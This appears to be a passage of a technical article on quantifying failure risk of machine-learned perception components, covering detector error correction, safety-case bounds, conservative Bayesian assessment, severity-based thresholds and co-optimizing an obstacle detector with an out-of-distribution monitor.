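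The same distortion makes a flag seem more trustworthy than it is in ordinary driving. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the formula for a diagnostic test's positive predictive value, the probability that someone with a positive result has the disease. Here, a flag is the positive result and a missed hazard is the disease, counting only images to which the classifier answered 0. In ordinary driving, 3 of the 199 flags on these images (1.5%) are justified, compared with 150 of 249 (60%) in the test set with extra hazards.

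The remedy is to estimate each rate from suitable data and combine the estimates in the formula. The extra hazards give estimates of m and c, images without hazards give a and d, and recordings of ordinary driving give h. With 250 misses in the larger set of hazards, the interval for c narrows from 15–95% to about 54–66%. The method works only if the added hazards resemble those on the road. For example, adding many pedestrians in bright daylight would make the estimate of m too low.

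### Correcting for a detector's own errors

To measure h in ordinary driving, people would have to label many images. The classifier could count hazards instead, but its errors would distort the result. In the running example, it outputs 1 on 194 of 10,000 images (95 correct detections and 99 false alarms), although only 100 contain a hazard.

The known error rates make it possible to correct this count. The share of images on which the classifier answers 1 is

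share of 1s = h × (1 − m) + (1 − h) × a

Solving for h gives

h = (share of 1s − a) / (1 − m − a) = (0.0194 − 0.01) / 0.94 = 0.01

Epidemiologists use this correction to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* notes that the correction fails when the test is equally likely to be positive for people with and without the disease. The denominator is then zero, and the results contain no information about how common the disease is.

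The correction also needs error rates that are accurate for the setting, as *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes. Suppose the classifier's false alarm rate on one road is 0.5%, but the analyst uses the 1% measured elsewhere. The classifier would answer 1 on 1.445% of images, and the corrected hazard rate would be 0.47%, less than half the true value. On a road with no hazards and a false alarm rate of 0.8%, the same correction would give a negative hazard rate. *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* replaces negative estimates with zero. This avoids an impossible value but can hide a sign that the assumed error rates are wrong.

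Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues apply the correction to out-of-distribution detectors. They count a detector's flags over a recent stretch of inputs and correct the count to estimate what share of the inputs differs from the training data. They then average the network's accuracy on familiar and shifted data, weighting each by its estimated share of the inputs. This gives a running estimate of accuracy without new labels. A longer stretch makes the estimate steadier but slower to respond when conditions change.

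They tested the method on five image datasets by mixing familiar and shifted images in known proportions. The table gives each network's accuracy and the best detector's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its success rates on familiar and shifted images. A detector that guesses scores 0.5.

| Dataset | Accuracy on familiar images | Accuracy on shifted images | Best detector |
|---|---|---|---|
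| NICO++ (objects in different surroundings) | 0.94 | 0.24–0.27 | 0.90 |
| CCT (wildlife cameras) | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| Office31 (different cameras) | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| OfficeHome (photographs, art and clip art) | 0.40 | 0.11–0.30 | 0.61 |
| Polyps (different hospitals and equipment) | 0.87 | 0.33–0.74 | 0.75 |

The estimated accuracy was typically wrong by 0.01 to 0.1. The accuracy on familiar images, which is the figure usually quoted, did about as well when shifts were rare, but its error was often ten or more times as large when shifts were common. For NICO++, it would be wrong by almost 0.7 if every image were shifted.

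The correction is less stable for a weak detector because the denominator is small. At a balanced accuracy of 0.61, the denominator is 0.22, so any error in the observed share of flags becomes about 4.5 times as large. The other main source of error, as in the polyp cost estimates, was using a single accuracy figure for all shifted images.

An estimate with an error of 0.01 to 0.1 is accurate enough to detect that a network has stopped working well in new conditions, but not to measure the braking classifier's miss rate, which is only 0.05.

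### Adding use outside the intended scope

Test images come from the conditions that the designers had in mind, but a car may leave those conditions. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, include this possibility in an upper limit on the failure probability:

P(undetected failure) ≤ T × (1 − O − D) + O

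T is the highest failure probability within the intended scope that is consistent with the test results, O is the probability of use outside that scope, and D is the share of failures that a monitor detects. Nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the scope, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the component always fails there, which is why O is added in full.

Their example is a network that recognizes stop signs on German roads. The target is 99.99% confidence that it misses no more than 0.2% of stop signs without a warning. If testing were the only evidence, the network would have to miss fewer than 149 signs in 100,000 images. The next table shows how the highest acceptable value of T changes as they add other factors. The last column also assumes that 0.1% of the test images are mislabeled and that every wrong label hides a failure.

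| Factors included | Highest acceptable T | With label errors |
|---|---|---|
| Testing only | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Use outside the scope (0.05% of cases) | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| A monitor that detects failures | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| A location check that detects when the car has left Germany | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

The example also shows how little data there is on a monitor's catch rate. At a miss rate of about 0.2%, 100,000 images of stop signs contain only about 200 misses. The monitor detects 85 of them, or 42.5%, but Kläs and colleagues can conclude with 99.99% confidence only that its catch rate is at least 30%.

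The formula subtracts the monitor's detections as if every use were within the scope, which slightly overstates them, by less than one in a million in this example. The probability of use outside the scope matters much more. In the braking example, if 1% of hazards occurred outside the scope and the system missed all of them, the risk from missed hazards would rise from 0.2 to about 0.3. An estimate like that 1% usually comes partly from expert judgement, because testing alone cannot provide it.

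Kläs and colleagues give no numerical credit to advanced out-of-distribution detectors for recognizing use outside the scope. Engineers can measure how often such a detector flags inputs from within the scope, but they can't measure how often it would flag inputs from outside without a representative sample of them. Kläs and colleagues still recommend these detectors as a last line of defence. For the location check, by contrast, engineers can estimate how often cars cross the border and how reliably satellite positioning detects it.

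### Logs that omit the type of failure

Once a system is in use, its logs can provide far more data than any test set. But a log may record that the system failed without recording whether the failure was a false alarm or a miss. In the running example, the classifier alone makes 104 errors in 10,000 images. Without knowing the kind of each error, the risk could be anything from about 0.01, if all were false alarms, to about 10, if nearly all were misses.

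It can be difficult to tell afterwards whether a car needed to brake, because braking changes what happens next. If the car brakes and nobody is hurt, this doesn't show that braking was necessary. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes how analysts can use the logged data to simulate what would have happened without the intervention. The answer then depends on the quality of the simulation.

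Salako and Muhammad show that missing types can make even a claim about the total failure rate too optimistic. Their model uses separate probabilities, P for a false positive and Q for a false negative. Both are joint probabilities, so for the braking classifier P is (1 − h) × a and Q is h × m. The assessor wants to know how confident they can be that P + Q is below some limit.

In Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of P and Q, and updates it as evidence arrives. Few assessors could justify a complete prior, so Salako and Muhammad use conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a few beliefs, and the method finds the prior compatible with them that gives the lowest confidence after updating on the evidence.

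In their main example, the assessor is initially 90% confident that the classifier meets a very strict accuracy target. The assessor also believes that no classifier is perfect, which can mean either that P + Q has a minimum value or that P and Q each have one. The four theorems cover the possible combinations:

| | Types of failure unknown | Types of failure known |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum for P + Q only | Theorem 1 | Theorem 3 |
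| Separate minimums for P and Q | Theorem 2 | Theorem 4 |

If the claimed limit is no stricter than the accuracy target, the lowest justified confidence has the same form in each theorem:

confidence = w × G / [w × G + (1 − w) × B]

Here w is the initial confidence that the classifier meets its target. G is the lowest probability of the observed record among classifiers that meet the target, and B is the highest among classifiers that exceed the claimed limit.

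All four theorems give the same answer if the record contains no failures, but they differ after a single failure. Suppose the failure was a false alarm. If the assessor doesn't know the type, G is above zero, because any imperfect classifier fails sometimes. If the assessor knows the type but has set a minimum only for P + Q, the method has to include the possibility of a good classifier that occasionally misses hazards but never raises a false alarm. Such a classifier could not have produced this record, so G is zero and later successes cannot restore any confidence.

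With separate minimums for P and Q, confidence can recover, but slowly. In one case, the first failure comes after about 900 billion correct classifications. Theorem 4 then requires about 10 trillion more without a failure to return to 95% confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as the theorems that ignore the type require.

Conservative inference guarantees the lowest confidence only for a given body of evidence and statistical model. Leaving out whether each failure was a false positive or a false negative changes both, so the resulting confidence may be higher than an assessor who knew the types could justify. Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the confidence for every possible combination of types and using the lowest. If a log contains two failures of unknown type, the assessor considers two false positives, two false negatives, and one of each.

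The permanent loss of confidence depends on an extreme prior, which allows that a good classifier might never raise a false alarm. Few engineers would believe this, and those with evidence against it can use Theorem 4. The minimum probabilities they choose then affect how long recovery takes. In the main example, each minimum is as low as 10⁻¹⁵, which is far too small to measure.

The theorems also assume that successive classifications are independent. When Salako and Muhammad allowed for some doubt about this assumption, a growing failure-free record first raised confidence and eventually lowered it. A very long run of successes can be a sign that the system has stayed in easy conditions.

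### Failure rates for each driving situation

If failure rates depend on conditions, one can estimate them separately for each condition. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides driving into situations such as "rainy and night" or "clear and daytime", estimates a success rate for each, and combines the estimates according to how often each situation occurs.

They start each estimate with two imaginary observations, one success and one failure, so that a handful of real ones can't produce an extreme result. The estimated success rate is

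(successes + 1) / (successes + failures + 2)

Herd and colleagues applied this to a network trained to detect people and other objects in images of traffic. The table shows how many people the network found in several situations.

| Situation | People in the images | People found | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 24,650 | 16,101 | 0.653 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 0.650 |
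| Rainy, night | 375 | 218 | 0.581 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 0.250 |

The poor result in fog has almost no effect on the overall rate of 65%, so it is easy to miss. Herd and colleagues say that performance in fog at dawn or dusk appears adequate but needs more testing. Their figures suggest a worse problem. A 95% confidence interval for 5 out of 22 runs from about 8% to 45%, so the true rate is probably well below 65%. However, if several of the 22 people appeared in the same image, there is less independent evidence than the count suggests.

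Combining the situations gives the same overall success rate as pooling all the images, 0.653, but with much more uncertainty, because some situations have little data and the frequency of each is itself an estimate. The paper's measure of uncertainty is about 21 times as high as with pooling, which is equivalent to having about 1,150 observations instead of 24,650. A confidence interval would be about 4.6 times as wide.

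Defining situations in more detail leaves less data for each one. Ten conditions with two values each give 1,024 situations. The test images already had only one observation of a truck on a foggy night. The network missed the truck, so the estimated success rate is one in three, which mostly reflects the imaginary observations. Catch rates would have even less data, since the braking test had only five misses to divide among all the situations.

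Mislabeling situations can also hide a problem. When Herd and colleagues labeled some clear-day results as foggy dawns, the estimated success rate in fog rose. The combined estimate gives no weight to undefined situations, and it counts missing a distant person the same as missing one directly ahead of the car.

### Whether software can have a failure probability

All these methods assume that it makes sense to assign software a failure probability, which some engineers dispute. Hardware wears out and breaks at unpredictable times, but a program in the same state gives the same output every time it receives the same input. Daniels and Tudor, in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, report that many practising engineers are suspicious of the claim that software failures are random and that hardware failure statistics therefore apply to them.

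The standards also differ on whether to accept such statistical techniques. According to Daniels and Tudor, IEC 61508 accepts them, while DO-178C, the guidance for aircraft software, rejects them. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (Kaindl and Kramer, 2020) adds that even IEC 61508 doesn't require quantifying the probability of software failure, but offers optional guidance for estimating it from earlier use of exactly the same software. ISO 26262 relies on a rigorous development process and includes no explicit estimate.

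The usual reply is that the randomness comes from the inputs. A classifier that always misses a certain kind of pedestrian still has a miss rate, because chance determines whether it encounters one on a given drive. The probability of failure therefore depends on both the program and the conditions in which it is used.

Process-based standards also make an implicit claim about probability. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) argues that checking requirements and code gives confidence that faults are rare, and people infer from this that failures are improbable. Rushby's *Aircraft Software Certification* questions how strong this inference is. Under DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, software associated with a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ had to meet 65 assurance objectives, and software associated with 10⁻⁹ had to meet 66. It is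 unclear why one more objective should make a failure a hundred times less likely.

The case for using probabilities is stronger for learned components. Kläs and colleagues point out that these components very probably contain remaining faults and that good techniques exist for estimating how often those faults cause failures. The practical objection that failure rates can be too low to measure by testing is also weaker here. It applies to a rate of one failure per billion hours, but a few hundred hazards are enough to get a reasonable estimate of a 5% miss rate.

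Kaindl and Kramer proposed using an upper limit from statistical learning theory in addition to the measured error rate, to account for the difference between a network's errors on its training data and on new data. They acknowledged that the available limits for deep networks were still orders of magnitude above the measured errors.

### A safety objective for a learned component

In aviation, a quantitative safety objective is the highest acceptable average probability of an event that reduces safety. Engineers divide it among a system's hardware components, while software has to meet process requirements instead. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) proposes giving learned components a share too.

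Pai's example is a network that detects "No Entry" signs as an aircraft taxis, so that the system can warn the pilots. A missing warning counts as a minor failure, for which the guidance allows a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour. A fault tree divides this probability among the components and limits the learned component to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

The next step is to translate this limit into one for a single image. The system examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign and confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six. A failure therefore requires at least seven misses. If each image has an independent miss probability p, then

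P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The failure probability reaches the limit when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A strict limit for the component thus becomes a modest requirement for each image.

Pai also calculates how many test images would be enough to estimate the miss rate to within 0.012, half the margin between 0.1 and 0.124. For a 99.9% probability of being this close, Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on sampling error, gives

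n ≥ ln(2 / 0.001) / (2 × 0.012²) ≈ 26,393

The images must be independent and representative. The inequality covers the worst case, and Pai notes that other methods would need fewer images. For a miss rate near 0.1, the normal approximation gives about 6,800 images.

The weak point is the assumption that the 12 images are independent, since they show the same sign from slightly different distances. A network that missed one sign in ten in every image, and detected the others every time, would meet the requirement of 0.1 per image but fail to confirm 10% of signs, 500 times the permitted rate. Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but argues that the assumption is acceptable for setting the requirements and not for verifying them, so engineers must test the component on realistic sequences. By the 3/n rule, confirming a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ would take about 15,000 independent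 approaches to a sign without a failure.

Pai's requirements cover only approaches where a sign is present, so a network that reported a sign in every image would meet them all. He plans to add false positives in later work and says the requirements are too optimistic without them.

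## Choosing a design by its risk

Many of the rates in the risk formula depend on the designer's choices, such as the confidence threshold, the size of the input images and whether to add a monitor. A designer can therefore calculate the risk of each possible design and choose the one with the lowest risk.

Training a network is also a search for low risk, but in the statistical sense of average loss on new data. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) point out in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* that safety engineers define risk differently. The two definitions match only if the loss for each error equals its severity and the data represent the conditions of use. Delseny and colleagues suggest training safety-related networks with a loss that penalizes harmful errors more. Yuhas and Easwaran keep standard training and minimize risk by changing the settings around it.

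### The best threshold for acting

Suppose a classifier gives the probability p that an image contains a hazard. Driving on has an expected loss of p × S0, and braking has an expected loss of (1 − p) × S1. Braking is better when

p × S0 > (1 − p) × S1, or p > S1 / (S0 + S1)

This applies the general rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), which is to choose the answer with the lowest expected cost. In the running example, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.001, so the car should brake even when the road is 99.8% likely to be clear. With severities of 3 and 1, the threshold is 0.25. The common default of 0.5 is right only if both errors are equally bad.

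The hazard rate doesn't appear in the threshold because it is already part of p. If hazards became ten times rarer, an image with a p of 0.002 would have a p of about 0.0002, and the car should no longer brake for it. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) calls it an "immensely useful property" of trustworthy probabilities that the designer knows how to adjust the threshold without retraining when hazard rates or severities change.

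If a correct action also has a severity, Sc, the threshold becomes S1 / (S0 − Sc + S1). For the cancer that is almost as deadly when found early as when found late (Sc = 950), the threshold rises from 0.001 to about 0.02.

*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the same rule to donated kidneys. A model decides whether to offer a kidney to patients in the normal order or depart from it. In the main results, wrongly departing from the order is treated as half as bad as wrongly keeping to it, so the model keeps to the order only if the probability that this is right is at least 2/3. The paper also reports results for six other ratios between the severities of the two errors, with thresholds from 0.10 to 0.91.

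### Scores that are not probabilities

The rule works only if the classifier's probabilities are calibrated, meaning they match observed frequencies. For example, one in 1,000 images with a p of 0.001 should contain a hazard. Delseny and colleagues warn that it is easy to turn a network's outputs into numbers that look like probabilities but don't match observed frequencies.

Another problem is that an obstacle detector scores each box separately, not the whole image. Suppose an image has ten boxes, each with an independent 10% chance of containing a pedestrian. The chance of at least one pedestrian is 65%, but the highest score is 0.1, so a car with a threshold of 0.25 would drive on.

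The usual remedy is to try many thresholds on labelled images and keep the one with the lowest risk. According to *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025), doing this with a poorly calibrated model amounts to recalibrating it. This takes a lot of data when the best threshold is very low. Near a probability of 0.001, for example, an engineer would need about 10,000 images with similar scores to find ten hazards.

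Good calibration doesn't guarantee good decisions. A classifier that gave every image a p of 0.01 would be perfectly calibrated in the running example, but the car would brake at every image. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) shows more generally that the standard measures of calibration error don't track the quality of decisions.

If p were exactly right for every image, the threshold rule would give the lowest risk possible from those images, called the Bayes risk. A monitor that examined the same image could not reduce it. Real classifiers leave room for improvement because, as *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) explains, even a calibrated score is an average over images whose true probabilities differ. Suppose a group of images all have a score of 0.0008, just below the threshold. An eighth of them show rain and have a true probability of 0.005,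 while the rest are dry and have a true probability of 0.0002. A monitor that flags rain would make the car brake for the rainy images, whose true probability is above the threshold, and not for the dry ones.

### Comparing a monitor with a tuned classifier

A designer who wants fewer missed hazards can add a monitor or lower the classifier's threshold. The table shows invented results for lowering the threshold in the running example without a monitor.

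| Miss rate | False alarm rate | Extra false alarms per extra hazard detected | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (original setting) | 1% | | 0.510 |
| 2% | 3% | 66 | 0.230 |
| 1% | 10% | 693 | 0.199 |
| 0.5% | 25% | 2,970 | 0.298 |

A missed hazard is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, so lowering the threshold reduces the risk as long as it adds fewer than 1,000 false alarms for each extra hazard detected. In 10,000 images, lowering it to reach a 2% miss rate prevents three misses and adds 198 false alarms, while the monitor prevents three misses and adds 196 unneeded actions. A designer could therefore get the monitor's whole benefit by lowering the threshold instead.

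A fair comparison sets the best classifier alone against the best combination of classifier and monitor. If the monitor still caught 60% of misses at every threshold, the best combination would have a risk of 0.129, which is 35% below the tuned classifier's 0.199. The earlier 55% reduction was relative to an untuned classifier. But the hazards that a classifier misses at a low threshold may be harder for the monitor to catch too. If the monitor caught only 20% of misses at the three lower thresholds, the best combination would have a risk of 0.197, almost the same as the tuned classifier alone.

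The threshold rule also shows whether a flag should change the car's decision. When the original classifier outputs 0, 1.5% of flagged images contain a hazard, compared with 0.02% of unflagged ones. The threshold of 0.1% lies between these figures, so for these images the car should brake if there is a flag and drive on otherwise.

Researchers often set a monitor's threshold without using severities. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), monitors that trigger braking in simulated traffic use thresholds that maximize Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. For a classifier, maximizing J minimizes risk only if S0 / S1 equals (1 − h) / h, which is 99 in the running example. Maximizing J would select the setting with a 2% miss rate, although the setting with a 1% miss rate has a lower risk.

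The best threshold also depends on the test data. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, set thresholds for 24 monitors and tested them on nine kinds of unfamiliar, distorted or manipulated images. The monitors did best when the tuning data included the kind of image used in the test, and adding unrelated kinds made them worse. When Dang and colleagues tuned for F1, a popular accuracy measure, the monitor rejected every image in 116 of 864 experiments.

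### Two networks on one processor

A monitor also uses computing time, which was the problem Yuhas and Easwaran wanted to solve. Their small computer, an Nvidia Jetson Nano with 2 GB of memory, runs the obstacle detector and the monitor in turn on its graphics processor. A network with larger input images can detect smaller details but takes longer to run, so a more accurate monitor leaves less time for the obstacle detector.

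In the running example, suppose a slower monitor raises the catch rate from 60% to 70% but makes the classifier late on 2% of hazards. The classifier now fails to report 6.9% of hazards in time, up from 5%. If the monitor also flags 70% of the hazards for which the classifier is late, the risk from missed hazards rises from 0.200 to 0.207 despite the higher catch rate.

Yuhas and Easwaran therefore choose the settings of both networks together. They look for the design with the lowest risk, subject to

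average processor use ≤ average processor use of the baseline

where the baseline is the best obstacle detector without a monitor. Processor use is the share of the time between one image and its deadline during which the processor is busy. With this limit, the new design can replace the old one without taking time from the car's other software. The limit applies to the average, so a design can satisfy it and still be late on some images. The risk formula accounts for those.

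The settings are the image size for each network, the two confidence thresholds and the type of monitor. One type, the β-VAE, compresses each image into a set of numbers and checks only those numbers. The other then reconstructs the image from the numbers and measures how much the result differs from the original, which takes longer.

Yuhas and Easwaran used the driving simulator CARLA to record 100 clips of 500 images each, then added artificial rain. They trained the obstacle detector, a small version of the YOLO network, on 6,000 images with little or no rain. They trained the monitor on 4,000 images and calibrated it on 2,000. They measured running times on 1,000 images.

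### The search for the best pair

Testing a design means training two networks. To limit the number of tests, Yuhas and Easwaran used Bayesian optimization, which works as follows:

1. Train and test a few designs chosen at random.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts the risk of every untested design and how uncertain each prediction is.
3. Choose the design with the highest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which it would beat the best design so far, counting zero if it doesn't.
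4. Train and test that design, then return to step 2. Stop when the lowest risk has not improved for a set number of rounds.

Expected improvement balances promising designs against unexplored ones. Suppose the lowest risk so far is 0.24. A design with a predicted risk of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.01 has an expected improvement of about 0.0008. A design with a worse predicted risk of 0.30 but a standard deviation of 0.10 has an expected improvement of 0.017, so the search would test it first.

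Choosing the thresholds needs no extra training because the networks' scores for the test images stay the same. A program can calculate the risk at every pair of thresholds and keep the lowest. If a design uses too much processor time, the program records an arbitrarily high risk for it, which steers the search away from that design.

Yuhas and Easwaran also divided the designs into four partitions, according to whether each network's images were small or large, and searched each partition separately. This makes the search less likely to settle on a design that is better than similar designs but not the best overall. In three-quarters of 100 trials, the search found the lowest risk within 30 rounds, faster than a grid search that tried sizes at regular intervals.

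If each partition started with five designs and gained one per round, the Bayesian search would test about 140 pairs of networks in 30 rounds. The full grid has 784 combinations (14 image sizes for the obstacle detector, 28 for the monitor and two types of monitor). Because the two networks train separately, an engineer could test every combination by training only 70 networks, 14 obstacle detectors and 56 monitors. That may take less training than the Bayesian search. The search becomes more useful when there are many more settings or when the networks have to train together.

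### The 42.3% reduction

The table shows the best designs that Yuhas and Easwaran found.

| | Obstacle detector alone | With monitor | With monitor, longer deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 250 ms | 250 ms | 333 ms |
| Lowest risk | 0.6337 | 0.2104 | 0.2735 |
| Obstacle detector's image size (pixels) | 192 × 192 | 160 × 160 | 384 × 384 |
| Obstacle detector's threshold | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.61 |
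| Monitor's image size (pixels) | | 64 × 64 | 16 × 16 |
| Average processor use | 92.5% | 92.3% | 66.5% |

With the 250-millisecond deadline, the obstacle detector's best image size was smaller with a monitor than without one, so an engineer who added a monitor to the best existing detector would have missed the best combination. The β-VAE monitor always gave a lower risk than the slower type, which missed too many deadlines. With a 200-millisecond deadline, no design met the limit on processor use.

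Yuhas and Easwaran describe the result as a risk reduction of up to 42.3% at equal processor use. This figure is the difference between the two risks (0.6337 − 0.2104 = 0.4233), written as a percentage. The reduction relative to the baseline is 67%. The difference depends on the scale of the severities, so severities of 6 and 2 would have given "84.7%" for the same two designs, while the relative reduction would still be 67%.

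The results with the longer deadline suggest that these figures are imprecise. The lowest risk was 30% higher than with the shorter deadline, although Yuhas and Easwaran call the two results "on par". More time can't make the best possible design worse, because an engineer could reuse the 250-millisecond design and stop it after 250 milliseconds. So either the search missed a better design, or chance differences in training and testing affected the results. Chance can also make a winning design look better than it is, since the lowest of many noisy estimates is usually too low. Testing the chosen designs again on new images would correct for this.

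### The baseline and its missed deadlines

Yuhas and Easwaran tuned the baseline's threshold and image size, so they did not compare the monitor with a badly set classifier. They don't report the share of images on which the baseline's result was late, but their model implies that late results were essential to the reduction in risk.

If neither system ever missed a deadline, braking at every image would have a risk of at most 0.2104 under the model's independence assumption, as calculated earlier. An obstacle detector with a threshold close to zero brakes at practically every image, so tuning the baseline over the full range of thresholds would have brought its risk to 0.2104 or less. The reported gap therefore depends on missed deadlines. Either the monitor made up for them, or the published equations count them differently in the two systems.

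A baseline that brakes whenever the obstacle detector is late would also be a useful comparison. By the threshold rule, braking is the better response if more than a quarter of late images contain a hazard. This baseline needs only a timer, so comparing against it would show how much of the reduction requires a second neural network.

### Other severities

Yuhas and Easwaran gave a missed hazard a severity of 3 because it can lead to a head-on collision, and an unneeded action a severity of 1. They tested only this ratio. They don't give numerical probabilities for the two failures separately, so the next table uses invented ones that match the published risks. Without a monitor, the probability is 0.20 for a missed hazard and 0.0337 for an unneeded action. With a monitor, the probabilities are 0.03 and 0.1204.

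| Severity ratio, S0 / S1 | Risk without monitor | Risk with monitor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.134 | 0.135 | −1% |
| 1 | 0.234 | 0.150 | 36% |
| 3 | 0.634 | 0.210 | 67% |
| 10 | 2.034 | 0.420 | 79% |

These figures are for two fixed designs, but a designer who assigned other severities would search again and might choose different ones. At a ratio of 1,000, any design that missed hazards on more than one image in 1,000 would have a higher risk than a car that braked at every image. Unless the networks were very accurate, the search would probably lead to a car that brakes almost constantly.

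### Limits on error in place of a single risk

The same research group has also optimized monitors without using risk. *Design Methodology for Deep Out-of-Distribution Detectors in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yuhas, Ng and Easwaran, 2022) addresses the accuracy and speed of a single detector. *Compressing VAE-Based Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Embedded Deployment* (Bansal, Yuhas and Easwaran, 2024) presents a method for finding the fastest and smallest detector whose accuracy stays above a set limit. The method sets half of a network's weights to zero, removes the layer with the most zeros and trains the smaller network to imitate the original, repeating these steps until accuracy falls below the limit. For a detector that flags unusual brightness, it cut running time by 38% and lowered a standard accuracy score by only 1%.

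An accuracy limit doesn't show whether the time saved is worth the accuracy lost. In the running example, a drop in the catch rate from 60% to 57% adds 0.015 to the risk. The faster monitor would offset this if it reduced the share of hazards the classifier is late on by about 0.4 percentage points.

Milojevic, Zardini and colleagues (2025), in *CODEI*, reverse the problem that Yuhas and Easwaran set. They first use simulation to work out where a vehicle must be able to detect objects to plan a safe path. They then choose the sensors, software and computer that cover those positions with the least cost, weight or power. A position counts as covered if the miss rate and false alarm rate there are below set limits. In their case study, cameras gave the cheapest and lightest designs, while laser scanners used less energy and computing power. This method doesn't require severity values, but it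 ignores any benefit from reducing an error rate that is already below its limit.

Limits can also apply to lateness. *Ripple* (2026) presents a way to share one chip between a robot's ordinary software and its AI models, and in its tests, each ordinary task may miss at most 2% of its deadlines. The risk allowed by such a limit depends on the task. Being late on 2% of hazards would raise the risk of the braking classifier without a monitor by 0.19 if a missed hazard had a severity of 1,000, but by only 0.0006 if the severity were 3.
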